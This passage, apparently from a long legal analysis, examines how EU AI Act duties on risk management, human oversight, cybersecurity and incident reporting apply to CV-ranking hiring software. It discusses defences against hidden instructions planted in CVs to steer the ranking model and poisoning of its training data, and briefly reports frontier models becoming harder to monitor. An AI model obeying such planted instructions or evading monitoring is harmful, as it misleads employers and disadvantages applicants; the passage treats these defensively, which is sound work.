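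The more serious weakness is that approval can become routine. A recruiter with 20,000 requests to review may soon approve them in batches, and *c* would fall towards zero even though the log still showed a human decision for each one. The vendor would have to measure *c* for these approvals, as it would for a ranking, and could limit how many requests the agent may send in an hour. The agent would then work only as fast as the recruiter could review its requests, which is acceptable in recruitment because applicants can usually wait a day for an answer.

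In other fields, an agent may be useless if it has to wait for approval. One that balances an electricity grid, for example, might have to act within a second. A provider that lets it act without approval has to argue that human intervention is not "appropriate". That qualifier makes Article 14(4) workable for hiring agents, but here it removes most of the provision's protection.

The Commission has not yet explained how Article 14 applies to such systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible topic for future work. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

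## Do the security rules protect human oversight, and where do the two conflict?

A recruiter oversees the CV-ranking software through other software: a screen that shows the ranking and the reasons for each score, alerts about CVs that the system could not read properly, a log, and a button that stops the ranking. An attacker who compromises these tools can mislead the recruiter about what the system is doing. Article 15(5) requires a "high-risk AI system" to resist attacks but does not mention oversight tools, so it protects them only if they are part of the system.

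### Which oversight tools belong to the system?

Article 14(1), in the text that Eduverse reproduces, requires providers to design high-risk systems "with appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them. Because providers must include these tools in the design, the tools seem to be part of the system. Article 14(3) distinguishes oversight measures that the provider builds into the system from those that it identifies for the deployer to carry out. Article 15(5) should therefore protect the built-in measures, but its wording does not clearly extend to the others.

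Recital 97 of the Act supports this reading, because it gives a user interface as an example of a component that turns an AI model into an AI system. Nolte and colleagues also count user interfaces among a system's components. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), written when the Act was still a proposal, states that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the system as a whole and not directly to its internal components. On that view, the vendor does not have to prove that the review screen is secure by itself, but it must include the screen in its security assessment of the whole product.

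| Oversight tool in the hiring example | Who provides it | Does Article 15(5) cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation panel and alerts | Vendor, inside the product | Probably |
| Override and stop functions | Vendor, inside the product | Probably |
| Function that records events | Vendor, as Article 12 requires | Probably |
| Log files on the employer's own server | Employer | Doubtful |
| Dashboard that the employer builds from the vendor's scores | Employer | Probably not |
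| Rule that a second recruiter reads 20 low-ranked CVs per vacancy | Employer, on the vendor's instructions | No, because it is a working practice |

A vendor could exploit this division by selling only the scores and leaving each employer to build its own screen. This is not automatically unlawful, because Article 14(3) allows oversight through either type of measure. But the vendor would still have to work out what the screen must do, and should state in the instructions who may access it.

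Responsibility for cybersecurity also depends on how the provider delivers the system. In its non-binding guide, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, assigns all the cybersecurity measures to the provider if the provider runs the system as an online service. If the employer installs the software on its own machines, the two share the work. In both cases, AESIA still expects the employer to control its staff's access to the system and its control panel. Article 15(5) names only technical solutions. According to Nolte and colleagues, organisational measures reach deployers through Article 26(1), which requires them to follow the instructions for use.

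### The case against this reading

An opponent could argue that a page displaying a score is not part of the AI system, because Article 3 defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and the page infers nothing. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, also mentions software that is "not part of the AI system itself". If somebody changed only what the recruiter's screen displays, the model would still have produced the same ranking, so arguably nobody would have altered the system's outputs.

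An opponent of a broad reading could also argue that it would turn Article 15(5) into a general IT security law for every screen and database used alongside a model. AESIA treats configuration and integration flaws as borderline between AI cybersecurity and the security of the surrounding technology. The draft European cybersecurity standard leaves conventional IT security to other standards.

These arguments work for a dashboard that the employer built, but they are weaker for the vendor's own screen. The phrase in Annex IV refers to outside software that the system interacts with, whereas the same list includes the user interface in the general description of the AI system. Article 15(5) also covers attempts to alter a system's *use*, and a recruiter who acts on a falsified ranking is no longer using the system as the vendor intended. Gardhouse and colleagues take robustness under Article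 15 to include working as intended when people deliberately try to subvert a system's safeguards. Human oversight is arguably one of those safeguards.

Even if a court excluded the vendor's screen from Article 15(5), the vendor would still have to secure it. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight for as long as the system is in use, and oversight would hardly be effective if an outsider could switch off the alerts. The exclusion would mainly affect how the vendor proves compliance, because proof of cybersecurity under another EU law would not cover a screen that only Article 14 protects.

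### Explanations and confidentiality

Suppose the explanation panel shows a recruiter that a 14-month career break lowered an applicant's score by 12 points. That explanation could expose the parental-leave fault that the vendor missed. But a large number of precise explanations can also reveal how the model works or whose data it was trained on.

AESIA lists excess information in a model's outputs as a vulnerability, and recommends tools that round the outputs or add statistical noise. For a recruiter, rounding is much better than adding noise. If scores of 71.4 and 70.9 both appear as 71, the recruiter sees that the applicants are practically equal, which is often more accurate than the difference the decimals suggest. Noise of up to three points could put the weaker applicant ahead, or give the same CV 69 in the morning and 74 in the afternoon. Article 14(4)(c) requires that the recruiter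 be able to interpret the output correctly, which such noise would make very difficult.

Interpretations differ on how far Article 15 protects a model from being copied. Gardhouse and colleagues read the article as covering how a system behaves under interference, not theft or copying of the model. AESIA includes model theft among the vulnerabilities that a provider should address under Article 15(5), partly because knowledge of a model can help with other attacks. The article's reference to "confidentiality attacks" is compatible with both readings. However, a vendor that hides explanations only to keep competitors from copying its product has a weak case, because Article 9 does not protect that commercial interest.

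The usual compromise is to give different readers different amounts of detail, which fits the Act's structure. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) describes three layers of explanation duties: technical documentation, instructions for deployers, and explanations that deployers owe to people affected by a decision. The vendor could describe the full scoring logic in the technical documentation, show recruiters the main factors and roughly how much each one counts, and help the employer give applicants the main reasons for a decision.

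The vendor should then test whether recruiters can still catch errors with the reduced panel. If they catch 60 of 100 planted errors with the full panel and 57 with the reduced one, little is lost, but if they catch only 30, the reduced panel leaves out too much.

### Override rights and access control

Because recruiters must be able to override the ranking, each of their accounts can change who gets an interview. If 200 recruiters can edit every vacancy, one stolen password endangers every ranking in the company. Limiting each recruiter to their own five vacancies reduces the number of rankings at risk to five.

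AESIA recommends that providers and deployers follow the principle of least privilege, under which people receive only the access their work requires. It also recommends that they audit access regularly and immediately withdraw rights a person no longer needs. For providers, it further recommends requiring a second proof of identity besides the password at login. AESIA's guide interprets "unauthorised third parties" to include insiders who act outside their functions, although the Act's wording fits insiders badly.

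Access controls can also undermine human oversight. If recruiters have to log in again and wait a day for approval to move one candidate from 57th place to 15th, many will accept the ranking instead, so the controls the vendor added to protect accounts would worsen automation bias.

A sensible design requires more checks for more powerful actions. A recruiter could give a short reason and move one candidate immediately, while a change to 50 candidates or to the scoring settings would need a second person. The employer should also give a colleague the right to step in. AESIA advises deployers to arrange replacements for any function that only one person performs, since otherwise a single resignation could leave nobody able to intervene.

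### Stopping a system that people depend on

Stopping the CV-ranking software for a day does little harm, but stopping a high-risk system that sorts emergency calls could be dangerous. Suppose a control room receives 60 calls an hour and its staff can prioritise only 40 by hand. Every hour without the software adds 20 calls to the queue, and some of those callers may be having a heart attack. Article 14(4)(e) requires a stop function where appropriate, while Article 15(1) requires consistent performance. AESIA also counts attacks that make a system unavailable among the main threats.

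Article 14(4)(e) makes the two articles easier to reconcile, because it requires a halt "in a safe state" and allows a procedure similar to a stop button. Punzi and colleagues therefore ask providers of recruitment software how they have designed the interruption procedure. For emergency calls, the procedure could switch off the AI's prioritisation while calls keep coming in. A simple fixed rule, such as putting breathing problems first, could then sort the calls until more staff arrive.

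Buscemi and colleagues include both parts of this solution in their robustness checks: redundant components that take over after a failure, and a mechanism that transfers control to a person. But dispatchers who have not sorted calls by hand for two years may manage 25 an hour instead of 40, so they need to practice regularly.

The danger of a halt should also determine who can order one. In hiring, an unnecessary pause delays work by an afternoon at most, so every recruiter could have the right to pause the ranking, and only an administrator the right to restart it. An unnecessary halt in the control room could lead to deaths, so the operator might reserve the function for shift supervisors, provided that one is always on duty.

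### Logs and privacy

A log of every CV, score, explanation and click would help an employer check whether its recruiters correct the software's mistakes. It would also put applicants' addresses, career breaks and perhaps disabilities in one place, along with a minute-by-minute record of each recruiter's work. AESIA's recommendation to keep a history of inputs, so that the system can detect nearly identical ones, adds to this sensitive data. AESIA also wants the provider to involve its data protection officer from the design stage, and data protection law sets further limits.

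For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) of the Act sets a minimum for what the system must be able to record, including the input data that led to a match. It does not require a record of faces that matched nobody, so a camera network can satisfy this rule without storing an image of every passer-by.

A hiring vendor could apply the same idea by logging only the details someone may need to review a decision. The log might contain an application number, the software version, the score, any warnings, and the recruiter's action with a reason chosen from a short list. The CV would stay in the applicant database, where fewer people can open it and the employer deletes it on schedule.

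After the deletion, however, nobody can check whether a particular override was right. The employer could have someone review a random sample beforehand, perhaps 200 of 10,000 applications, and keep only the findings.

### Resistance to manipulation and ordinary accuracy

A vendor can train its model on deliberately manipulated CVs so that it learns to resist them, a method called adversarial training. Nolte and colleagues cite studies from 2019 to 2022 that found this training made models less accurate on ordinary inputs. Those studies predate the language models in many of today's hiring products, so a vendor has to measure the loss of accuracy on its own software.

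How often CVs are manipulated determines whether the loss is worthwhile. At the rate Zhang and colleagues found in their newer dataset, about ten in 9,000 CVs would contain an explicit hidden instruction. The other figures in this table are illustrative.

| Design | Ordinary errors in 9,000 CVs | Successful manipulations out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 360 (4.0%) | 8 |
| Model retrained on manipulated CVs | 405 (4.5%) | 2 |
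| Software scores only the visible text | 369 (4.1%) | 1 |

Retraining prevents six manipulations but causes 45 additional errors, which is a bad trade for applicants. If one CV in ten contained a hidden instruction, the same training would prevent about 540 manipulations and cause a similar number of additional errors. The vendor therefore has to revisit the decision as the share of manipulated CVs changes.

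Scoring only the visible text works better here because it leaves the model unchanged. It adds nine errors, since the filter also removes some harmless text from unusual files. AESIA similarly recommends cleaning the input to the extent that this does not compromise accuracy. According to the European Commission report from 2023, a system may comply through measures outside the model when the model itself is hard to secure, but compliance may not be feasible at all for some high-risk systems built on emerging technologies.

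The table's error rates could still mislead the vendor. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that claims to detect skin cancer with 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about the same. In hiring, overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point even if 30 of the 45 additional errors affected applicants with Polish CVs.

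Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that choosing a measure of accuracy always involves judging which errors matter most. A combined score can hide that judgement, so they favour reporting the separate measures. For example, a defence that makes the ranking software stricter might put forward fewer weak candidates but reject more strong ones.

### When a provider cannot maximise both

Article 9(4) calls for an appropriate balance in fulfilling the requirements and does not require a provider to maximise any of them. In practice, the vendor should first look for a design that avoids most of the conflict, as the visible-text filter does. It should then discard any design that fails a requirement, even if it has the fewest errors overall.

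In the table, having no defence leads to 368 errors and manipulations in total, and the filter leads to 370. The vendor still cannot leave out a defence, because software is not resilient if eight out of ten hidden instructions can steer it. Of the remaining designs, the vendor should choose the one with the lowest overall risk, taking into account how serious each error is and whom it harms. If no design remains, Article 9(4) offers no exemption, and the vendor is not allowed to sell the system.

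"As resilient as possible" in Article 15(4) fits awkwardly with this balance. But Article 9(4) concerns the combined application of all the requirements, so the phrase more plausibly means as resilient as a system can be while meeting the others.

Technical standards are unlikely to make the choice for the vendor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect them to support the procedure and leave the value judgements to providers and, ultimately, the enforcement authorities. An authority can review such a judgement only if the provider has recorded it. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include, where applicable:

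- decisions about trade-offs in the technical solutions that the provider adopted to meet the requirements;
- an assessment of the necessary human oversight measures, including technical help with interpreting the output;
- the cybersecurity measures in place;
- the metrics and test procedures, with dated and signed test reports;
- the expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups, and an account of why the metrics are appropriate;
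- a detailed description of the risk management system.

The first item covers only *technical* solutions. A rule requiring a supervisor to approve large overrides is organisational, so the vendor should explain its effect on oversight in the assessment of oversight measures or the description of risk management. The item on cybersecurity measures does not expressly require reasons either, so a vendor could list its login rules there without mentioning that they discourage recruiters from correcting the ranking. Smaller companies may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form, which the Commission must establish under Article 11.

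A useful entry on hidden text would describe the three designs, give their error rates for each group of applicants, and explain why the vendor rejected retraining. It would also state what would make the vendor reconsider the decision, such as a rise in manipulated CVs that the filter misses. This documentation is for authorities and notified bodies, so the vendor must separately tell the employer, in the instructions for use, which kinds of file the filter handles badly.

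## Who is responsible for each duty once the system is in use?

Once an employer has bought the CV-ranking software, the employer decides who reviews the rankings, how much time they get and what the job adverts say. Articles 9 and 15 still bind the vendor, and Article 14 requires it to deliver a system that people can oversee. Oversight in practice depends on the employer, whose duties are in Articles 26 and 27. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces both articles in the consolidated wording of 27 July 2026.

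| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Keeps the risk assessment up to date with data from actual use (Articles 9 and 72) | Monitors the system, reports risks and suspends use if necessary (Article 26(5)); some deployers assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) |
| Human oversight | Supplies the built-in tools and describes the other measures in the instructions (Articles 13 and 14) | Assigns people with competence, training, authority and support (Article 26(2)) |
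| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Keeps the system at an appropriate level throughout its lifecycle (Article 15) | Follows the instructions (Article 26(1)) and ensures that any input data it controls are relevant and representative (Article 26(4)) |
| Logs | Keeps those under its control (Article 16) | Keeps those under its control for at least six months (Article 26(6)) |

The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the system to help decide about them.

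Article 26(6) requires the employer to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which may be longer than six months, within the limits of data protection law. If an intruder poisons the ranking model in January and the vendor finds out in October, an employer that deletes its logs after six months can no longer tell which applicants the attack affected in its first weeks.

### A risk that Article 9 leaves out

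Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or information. A risk that only the employer can reduce therefore falls outside Article 9, even if it is serious.

Suppose an employer gives one recruiter 40 minutes to review 400 applications, which is six seconds each. The vendor can state in the instructions how long a proper review takes, and have the software alert the employer when the typical review lasts less than 30 seconds. Article 9 covers these measures because they involve information and design. But the vendor can't hire a second recruiter. Keeping each CV on the screen for a minute wouldn't help much either, since the recruiter could answer emails while waiting. The remaining problem is the employer's staffing decision, which Article 9(3) excludes.

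### Do the employer's own duties cover it?

If the instructions call for three minutes per application, the employer breaches Article 26(1), which requires deployers to take measures to ensure they follow the instructions. The oversight measures a provider specifies are part of those instructions, so an employer that ignores them is not following the instructions, though Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that deployers clearly have to carry out these measures.

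The case is harder if the instructions contain no review time. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". It is natural to count time as support, because a recruiter cannot use training or authority in six seconds. The employer could cite Article 26(3), which preserves its freedom to organise its resources, but that freedom is "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The employer may decide whether one recruiter does the work in a week or five do it in a day, but six seconds is hard to defend as a way of implementing a review. A court could decide either way on a less extreme figure, such as 45 seconds.

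Much therefore depends on whether the vendor states how long review takes, which it may not want to do. Reviewing 400 applications at three minutes each takes 20 hours, and software that openly requires that much time is harder to sell than a competitor's product that doesn't mention review time. But a vendor whose risk assessment relies on recruiters to catch errors has to tell the employer what that requires.

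Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and to send the results to the market surveillance authority. This duty applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to anyone who uses high-risk AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers are exempt. For example, a bank has to assess its lending software but normally not its hiring software.

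A city council that ranks applicants must carry out the Article 27 assessment. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups this may harm and how, how it will implement human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It does not expressly have to state the time spent on each application, but if it reported 9,000 applications and 15 hours of review a year, the authority could work out an average of six seconds each. Article 27 does not itself require the oversight to be good enough, so the authority would have to rely on Article 26 to object.

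Article 26(4) also helps when an employer words its adverts so that older applicants rank lower, another risk the vendor can hardly reduce. Although the employer doesn't control what applicants write, it controls the vacancy text, which is also an input. A demand for "digital natives" in an advert for an accountant is arguably irrelevant to the system's purpose of finding the best match for the job.

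### What information has to flow back?

Article 72 requires the vendor to monitor whether the system still meets the requirements throughout its lifetime, but employers hold much of the useful data. A vendor that runs the software as an online service can see scores and clicks, but not how well the people hired did in their jobs. If the software runs on the employer's own servers, the vendor may see nothing. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider "where relevant", but it doesn't specify what data to share. A careful vendor would agree in the contract on figures the employer will share, such as the typical review time and how often recruiters override the ranking.

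The text of the AI Omnibus published by the Future of Life Institute requires the Commission to issue guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the rules apply to hiring software.

If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the vendor or distributor and the authority without undue delay, rather than wait for a periodic review. "Risk" has a narrower meaning here than in Article 9. Article 79(1) takes the term from EU product safety law, where it means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, and applies it to health, safety and fundamental rights.

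The duty to suspend applies only when the danger arises from use "in accordance with the instructions". Read literally, it does not cover danger caused by six-second reviews that the instructions forbid, although the employer still has to correct its own use.

### What is a serious incident?

Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. The definition in Article 3(49), quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

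- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Hiring software can cause harm indirectly, even when the employer makes the final choice. The draft guidance gives the example of a system that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, leaving the employer to pursue only the applications that passed.

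The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did, and at most 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for a critical infrastructure disruption or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that discovers an incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. The Commission's draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer must take over its reporting duties.

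Under the Omnibus, a vendor that developed both the general-purpose model and the hiring product built on it will report to the Commission's AI Office instead.

Sources disagree on when the reporting duty in Article 73 starts. The Future of Life Institute's page gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The later date makes more sense. Although the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a later chapter, those sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, there are no high-risk systems to report on.

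### Must the vendor report an attack without a known victim?

Suppose an intruder poisons the training data so that the system ranks graduates of one college higher. By the time the vendor notices, employers have filled 300 vacancies, and nobody can identify any applicant who lost an interview because of the attack.

The software has malfunctioned, since the draft guidance counts any function that does not perform as intended as a malfunction. But a malfunction is only a serious incident if it *leads to* one of the listed harms. Losing an interview to a graduate of the favoured college is unfair, but that alone does not breach EU law on fundamental rights. According to the draft, the OECD calls an event that could cause harm a "hazard" and reserves "incident" for actual harm. The Act has no reporting category for hazards.

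The answer changes if the college's graduates are mostly men, because the attack may then have put women at a disadvantage across hundreds of vacancies. The vendor could not avoid reporting this just because no individual woman can prove that she would have got an interview. EU law can find discrimination without an identifiable victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice held that an employer discriminated directly by publicly stating that it would not hire people of a certain ethnic origin, although that case did not involve software.

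The Commission's draft would limit reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale". The definition of "serious incident" has no such limit. The Commission infers it from Article 73 covering only *serious* incidents, but this argument is weak because Article 3(49) already defines that term. The practical reason for the limit is better, since authorities could hardly deal with a report on every unlawful rejection. An attack that affected 300 vacancies might meet the threshold anyway.

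One could also argue for reporting nearly every successful attack. Rankings are personal data, and EU data protection law requires companies to keep such data secure in order to protect a fundamental right. If poor security let the intruder in, the company has arguably breached the kind of obligation Article 3(49) describes. The draft guidance does not address this argument, and it leaves for later how reports under the Act relate to those under data protection and cybersecurity law.

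Even if the attack is not a serious incident under Article 73, the vendor may have to inform the authority. Under Article 20, a provider that learns its system presents a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1) must immediately investigate and notify the authority. This duty has no deadline in days, but it applies even when harm is only potential, so it fits an attack with no known victim much better than Article 73 does.

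| What happened | Report as a serious incident? | Notify as a risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor stops the intruder before any ranking changes and closes the gap | No | Probably not |
| Graduates of one college rise in 300 vacancies, with no visible effect on a protected group | Probably not | Probably, because the next attack could discriminate |
| Women fall in 300 vacancies, but none can prove a lost interview | Probably | Yes |
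| One applicant rises by hiding text in a CV | No | Only if the software is generally open to such tricks |

The vendor will want to repair the model immediately, but retraining could destroy the evidence. Article 73(6) prohibits any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider informs the authorities first. An emergency repair may not count as an "investigation", but the draft guidance would require notice before any change that could impair the evaluation, including software updates, changes to log files and overwritten training data. The vendor should therefore switch off the ranking, save a copy of the poisoned model with its data and logs, notify the authority, and then retrain. It can do all of this on the same day.

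### When the threats change but the software does not

Software can become riskier without any change to its code. Suppose the vendor expected one serious attempt a year to break into its training data, with a 5% chance of success, and judged the risk acceptable. If attacks become cheaper and attackers make 20 such attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 64%, assuming the attempts are independent.

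The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a change of this kind on 24 November 2026, saying it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combine hacking software designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, but that AI had made them faster and more persistent and had reduced their costs.

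Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, had warned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a vast scale, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). At that point, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the growing number of known vulnerabilities. A vendor that reviews its risk assessment once a year could easily miss this shift. The warnings concern attacks on organisations in general, so they are most relevant to the vendor's servers and the recruiters' accounts, and are not evidence that more applicants hide text in their CVs.

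On a narrow reading, Article 15's duty of consistent performance throughout the lifecycle does not oblige the vendor to respond to new attacks. The system would only have to maintain the level of security the vendor set at the time of sale. Software sold in 2027 would still comply in 2030 if it resisted the attacks of 2027, even if newer attacks defeated it easily.

The broader reading is more convincing. Article 15(5) requires cybersecurity measures appropriate to the risks, and those risks have grown. Article 9 requires continuous risk management, and Article 72 requires the provider to evaluate whether the system *continues* to comply. On this reading, the provider has to reassess the risk of attacks and strengthen the software if its protection is no longer enough.

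Keeping the system secure also requires the employer's help. The instructions for use must state the system's expected lifetime and the necessary maintenance, including software updates. An employer that ignores a security update for six months therefore breaches Article 26(1), but only if the vendor's instructions told it to install such updates.

Older products are exempt until their design changes significantly. A small security fix should not end the exemption, but a thorough redesign might, so a vendor could prefer a series of small fixes to a safer redesign.

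### Suppliers of models and components

The vendor remains responsible for the parts it bought, so it relies on the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires with each supplier. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies this rule covers, and breaching it can now lead to the same fines as breaching most other obligations.

Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need a written agreement with the vendor, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The Act therefore requires an agreement even when a vendor downloads an openly available language model from a company it has never contacted. If the company doesn't reply to the vendor's request for an agreement, the vendor has to choose a different model or accept that it may be in breach.

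The agreement should also require the supplier of a component to issue security fixes for the product's whole expected lifetime, because threats change. Suppose the vendor buys a component that extracts text from CVs, and its maker stops issuing fixes after two years. The vendor must still comply with Article 15, so it would have to repair or replace the component itself.

### When the employer becomes the provider

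Article 25(1) transfers the provider's duties to a deployer, or any other third party, in three cases. They arise when a company does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which then remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

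The first would apply to a staffing agency that relabels the ranking software as its own, although a contract can assign the obligations differently. The second could apply to an employer that retrains the ranking model on its own staff records. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Changing a setting that the vendor meant customers to change would not qualify.

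It is less clear what happens if the employer leaves the software alone but connects it to an email system that automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60. This removes the recruiter's chance to intervene, which the vendor relied on to comply with Article 14. If the software and the email system now form one system, this is probably a substantial modification. Otherwise, the employer has at least ignored the instructions.

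The third case may be the easiest to trigger by accident. For example, a personnel department might paste 400 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a ranking. If the chatbot's provider did not intend it for recruitment, the employer has arguably changed the chatbot's purpose without altering its code. The employer would then be responsible for risk management, oversight tools and cybersecurity for a system it cannot inspect.

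The original provider normally has to help the employer, which under the Omnibus includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the chatbot's terms of use can therefore leave the employer with all three duties and no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to fulfil them.

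### Could a promise of payment show that oversight works?

Training records are weak evidence that recruiters would catch a bad ranking. In an economic model from September 2026, Bauer examines whether a provider could instead demonstrate working oversight by promising to pay the customer if the AI fails and the human backup does not correct the result. Such a promise would be too expensive for a provider with a poor backup. The penalties in the model are contractual payments, not fines under the Act.

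The payment must exceed the contract's value because the customer cannot prove every failure. If a contract is worth *v* and the customer can prove a failure with probability *θ*, the payment must be at least *v/θ*. For a EUR 100,000 contract and a 50% probability, that is EUR 200,000. The probability falls if the AI that checks the work is built on the same model as the AI that produced it, because the two share some errors. If it falls to 40%, the payment must be at least EUR 250,000. The payment must also stay within what the provider can pay and what courts will enforce.

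Bauer's main assumption concerns the courts. Under a UK Supreme Court ruling of 2015, a payment above the actual loss is enforceable unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that courts would accept effective human backup as such an interest, but only if such promises already allow customers to tell good providers from bad ones. The promises can do this only if courts enforce large enough payments. The multiple of the loss that courts enforce, *m*, therefore depends on itself:

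*m = 1 + λ·F(m)*

Here *λ* is the most that courts would add to the actual loss, expressed as a multiple of that loss. *F(m)* is the share of cases in which a payment of *m* times the loss is large enough to work.

Suppose *λ* is 2 and the multiples that different cases need are spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5. If everybody expects courts to enforce three times the loss, the promise works in every case, courts recognise the interest, and *m* stays at 3. If everybody expects them to enforce only the actual loss, the promise never works and *m* stays at 1. The tipping point between these outcomes is *m* = 2.

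If insurers withdraw and providers can pay at most 1.8 times the loss, the promise works in 30% of cases, so *m* falls to 1.6, then to 1.2 and finally to 1. It stays there even if the insurers return. Bauer concludes that insurers' January 2026 exclusions of generative AI could have this effect in England, where the model's tipping point is 1.77. A short or mild withdrawal would do no lasting damage. When Bauer adds random shocks, the market can recover, but usually only after a very long time.

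A proof checker has confirmed that the core mathematical conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that courts behave as assumed. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, knows of no court that has recognised this interest, and calibrated the model from legal sources instead of estimating it from data. A collapse would also do limited harm, because companies could redraft the payment as a main obligation of the contract, which the rules on penalties do not cover.

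The model fits a company that sells rankings and also provides the human reviewers better than it fits the CV-ranking vendor, whose customers supply the recruiters. The vendor would be unlikely to promise EUR 200,000 for the performance of recruiters whom its customers hire, train and allow six seconds per application. Even if it did, the money would go to the employer, not the rejected applicants.

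## Do the European technical standards join the duties together?

The vendor of the CV-ranking software has to decide which residual risk is "acceptable", how much security is "appropriate" and how much oversight the risk requires. Technical standards should help it decide by providing common definitions, steps and tests. They could also connect the three duties, for instance by requiring the vendor to work from a single list of risks.

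The 2026 drafts join the duties together only in part. The human oversight and cybersecurity drafts each have a clause that links them to risk management. But the drafts define risk in two different ways, some of their cross-references are out of date, and the risk management draft lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes these standards. Draft standards have numbers beginning with "prEN", and finished standards have numbers beginning with "EN". The free previews of the drafts on risk management (prEN 18228), logging (prEN 18229-1) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282) contain the introduction, the scope and many definitions, but show only the headings of the requirements. The German standards body DIN's free preview of the draft on human oversight (prEN 18229-3), *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is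 only a contents list, so it shows the draft's topics without its requirements.

### What a provider gains by following a standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a vendor that doesn't follow one gets no presumption of conformity and has to make its own case that its metrics, tests and limits are good enough.

The first AI Act standard cited in the Official Journal, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning a company's procedures for making sure its products comply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

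CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, lists the legal provisions for which the standard gives a presumption of conformity. These are most of Article 17 on quality management, Article 72 on post-market monitoring and one sentence of Article 11 on technical documentation. The list does not include Articles 9, 14 and 15, which cover risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. A vendor could easily overestimate what it gains from the standard, because the consumer organisation ANEC writes in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that EN 18286 also addresses these three subjects. The final version may differ from the draft in detail, but a standard on company procedures is unlikely to settle whether a particular product is secure.

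The table also makes the presumption for the risk management part of Article 17 conditional on the vendor's risk management system complying with Article 9, which the vendor has to show by other means. For example, the vendor might have an excellent procedure under which two managers sign every risk assessment, but their signatures don't make the risk acceptable if the assessment overlooks the fault that pushes Polish CVs down the ranking.

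An annex to the same draft assigns each duty its own standard, and splits Article 15 between a standard on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) and the cybersecurity standard. A vendor that wants the presumption of conformity for all three duties will therefore need at least four standards, and they have to fit together.

### How the oversight draft connects to risk management

Clause 5.2 of the oversight draft is headed "Risk-management integration", and its first subclause covers identifying "risk scenarios". That term also appears in the contents of the risk management draft, where an annex explains how hazards, risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms relate. A vendor could therefore use the same scenario for both standards. In the hiring example, the hazard might be a model trained on few Polish CVs, and the scenario might be an employer receiving twelve of them for one vacancy.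 The hazardous situation would be a good applicant ranked 40 places too low, and the harm would be a lost interview. The vendor would then have to work out when in this chain of events a recruiter could step in.

The remaining subclauses of 5.2 cover several problems that make oversight fail in practice:

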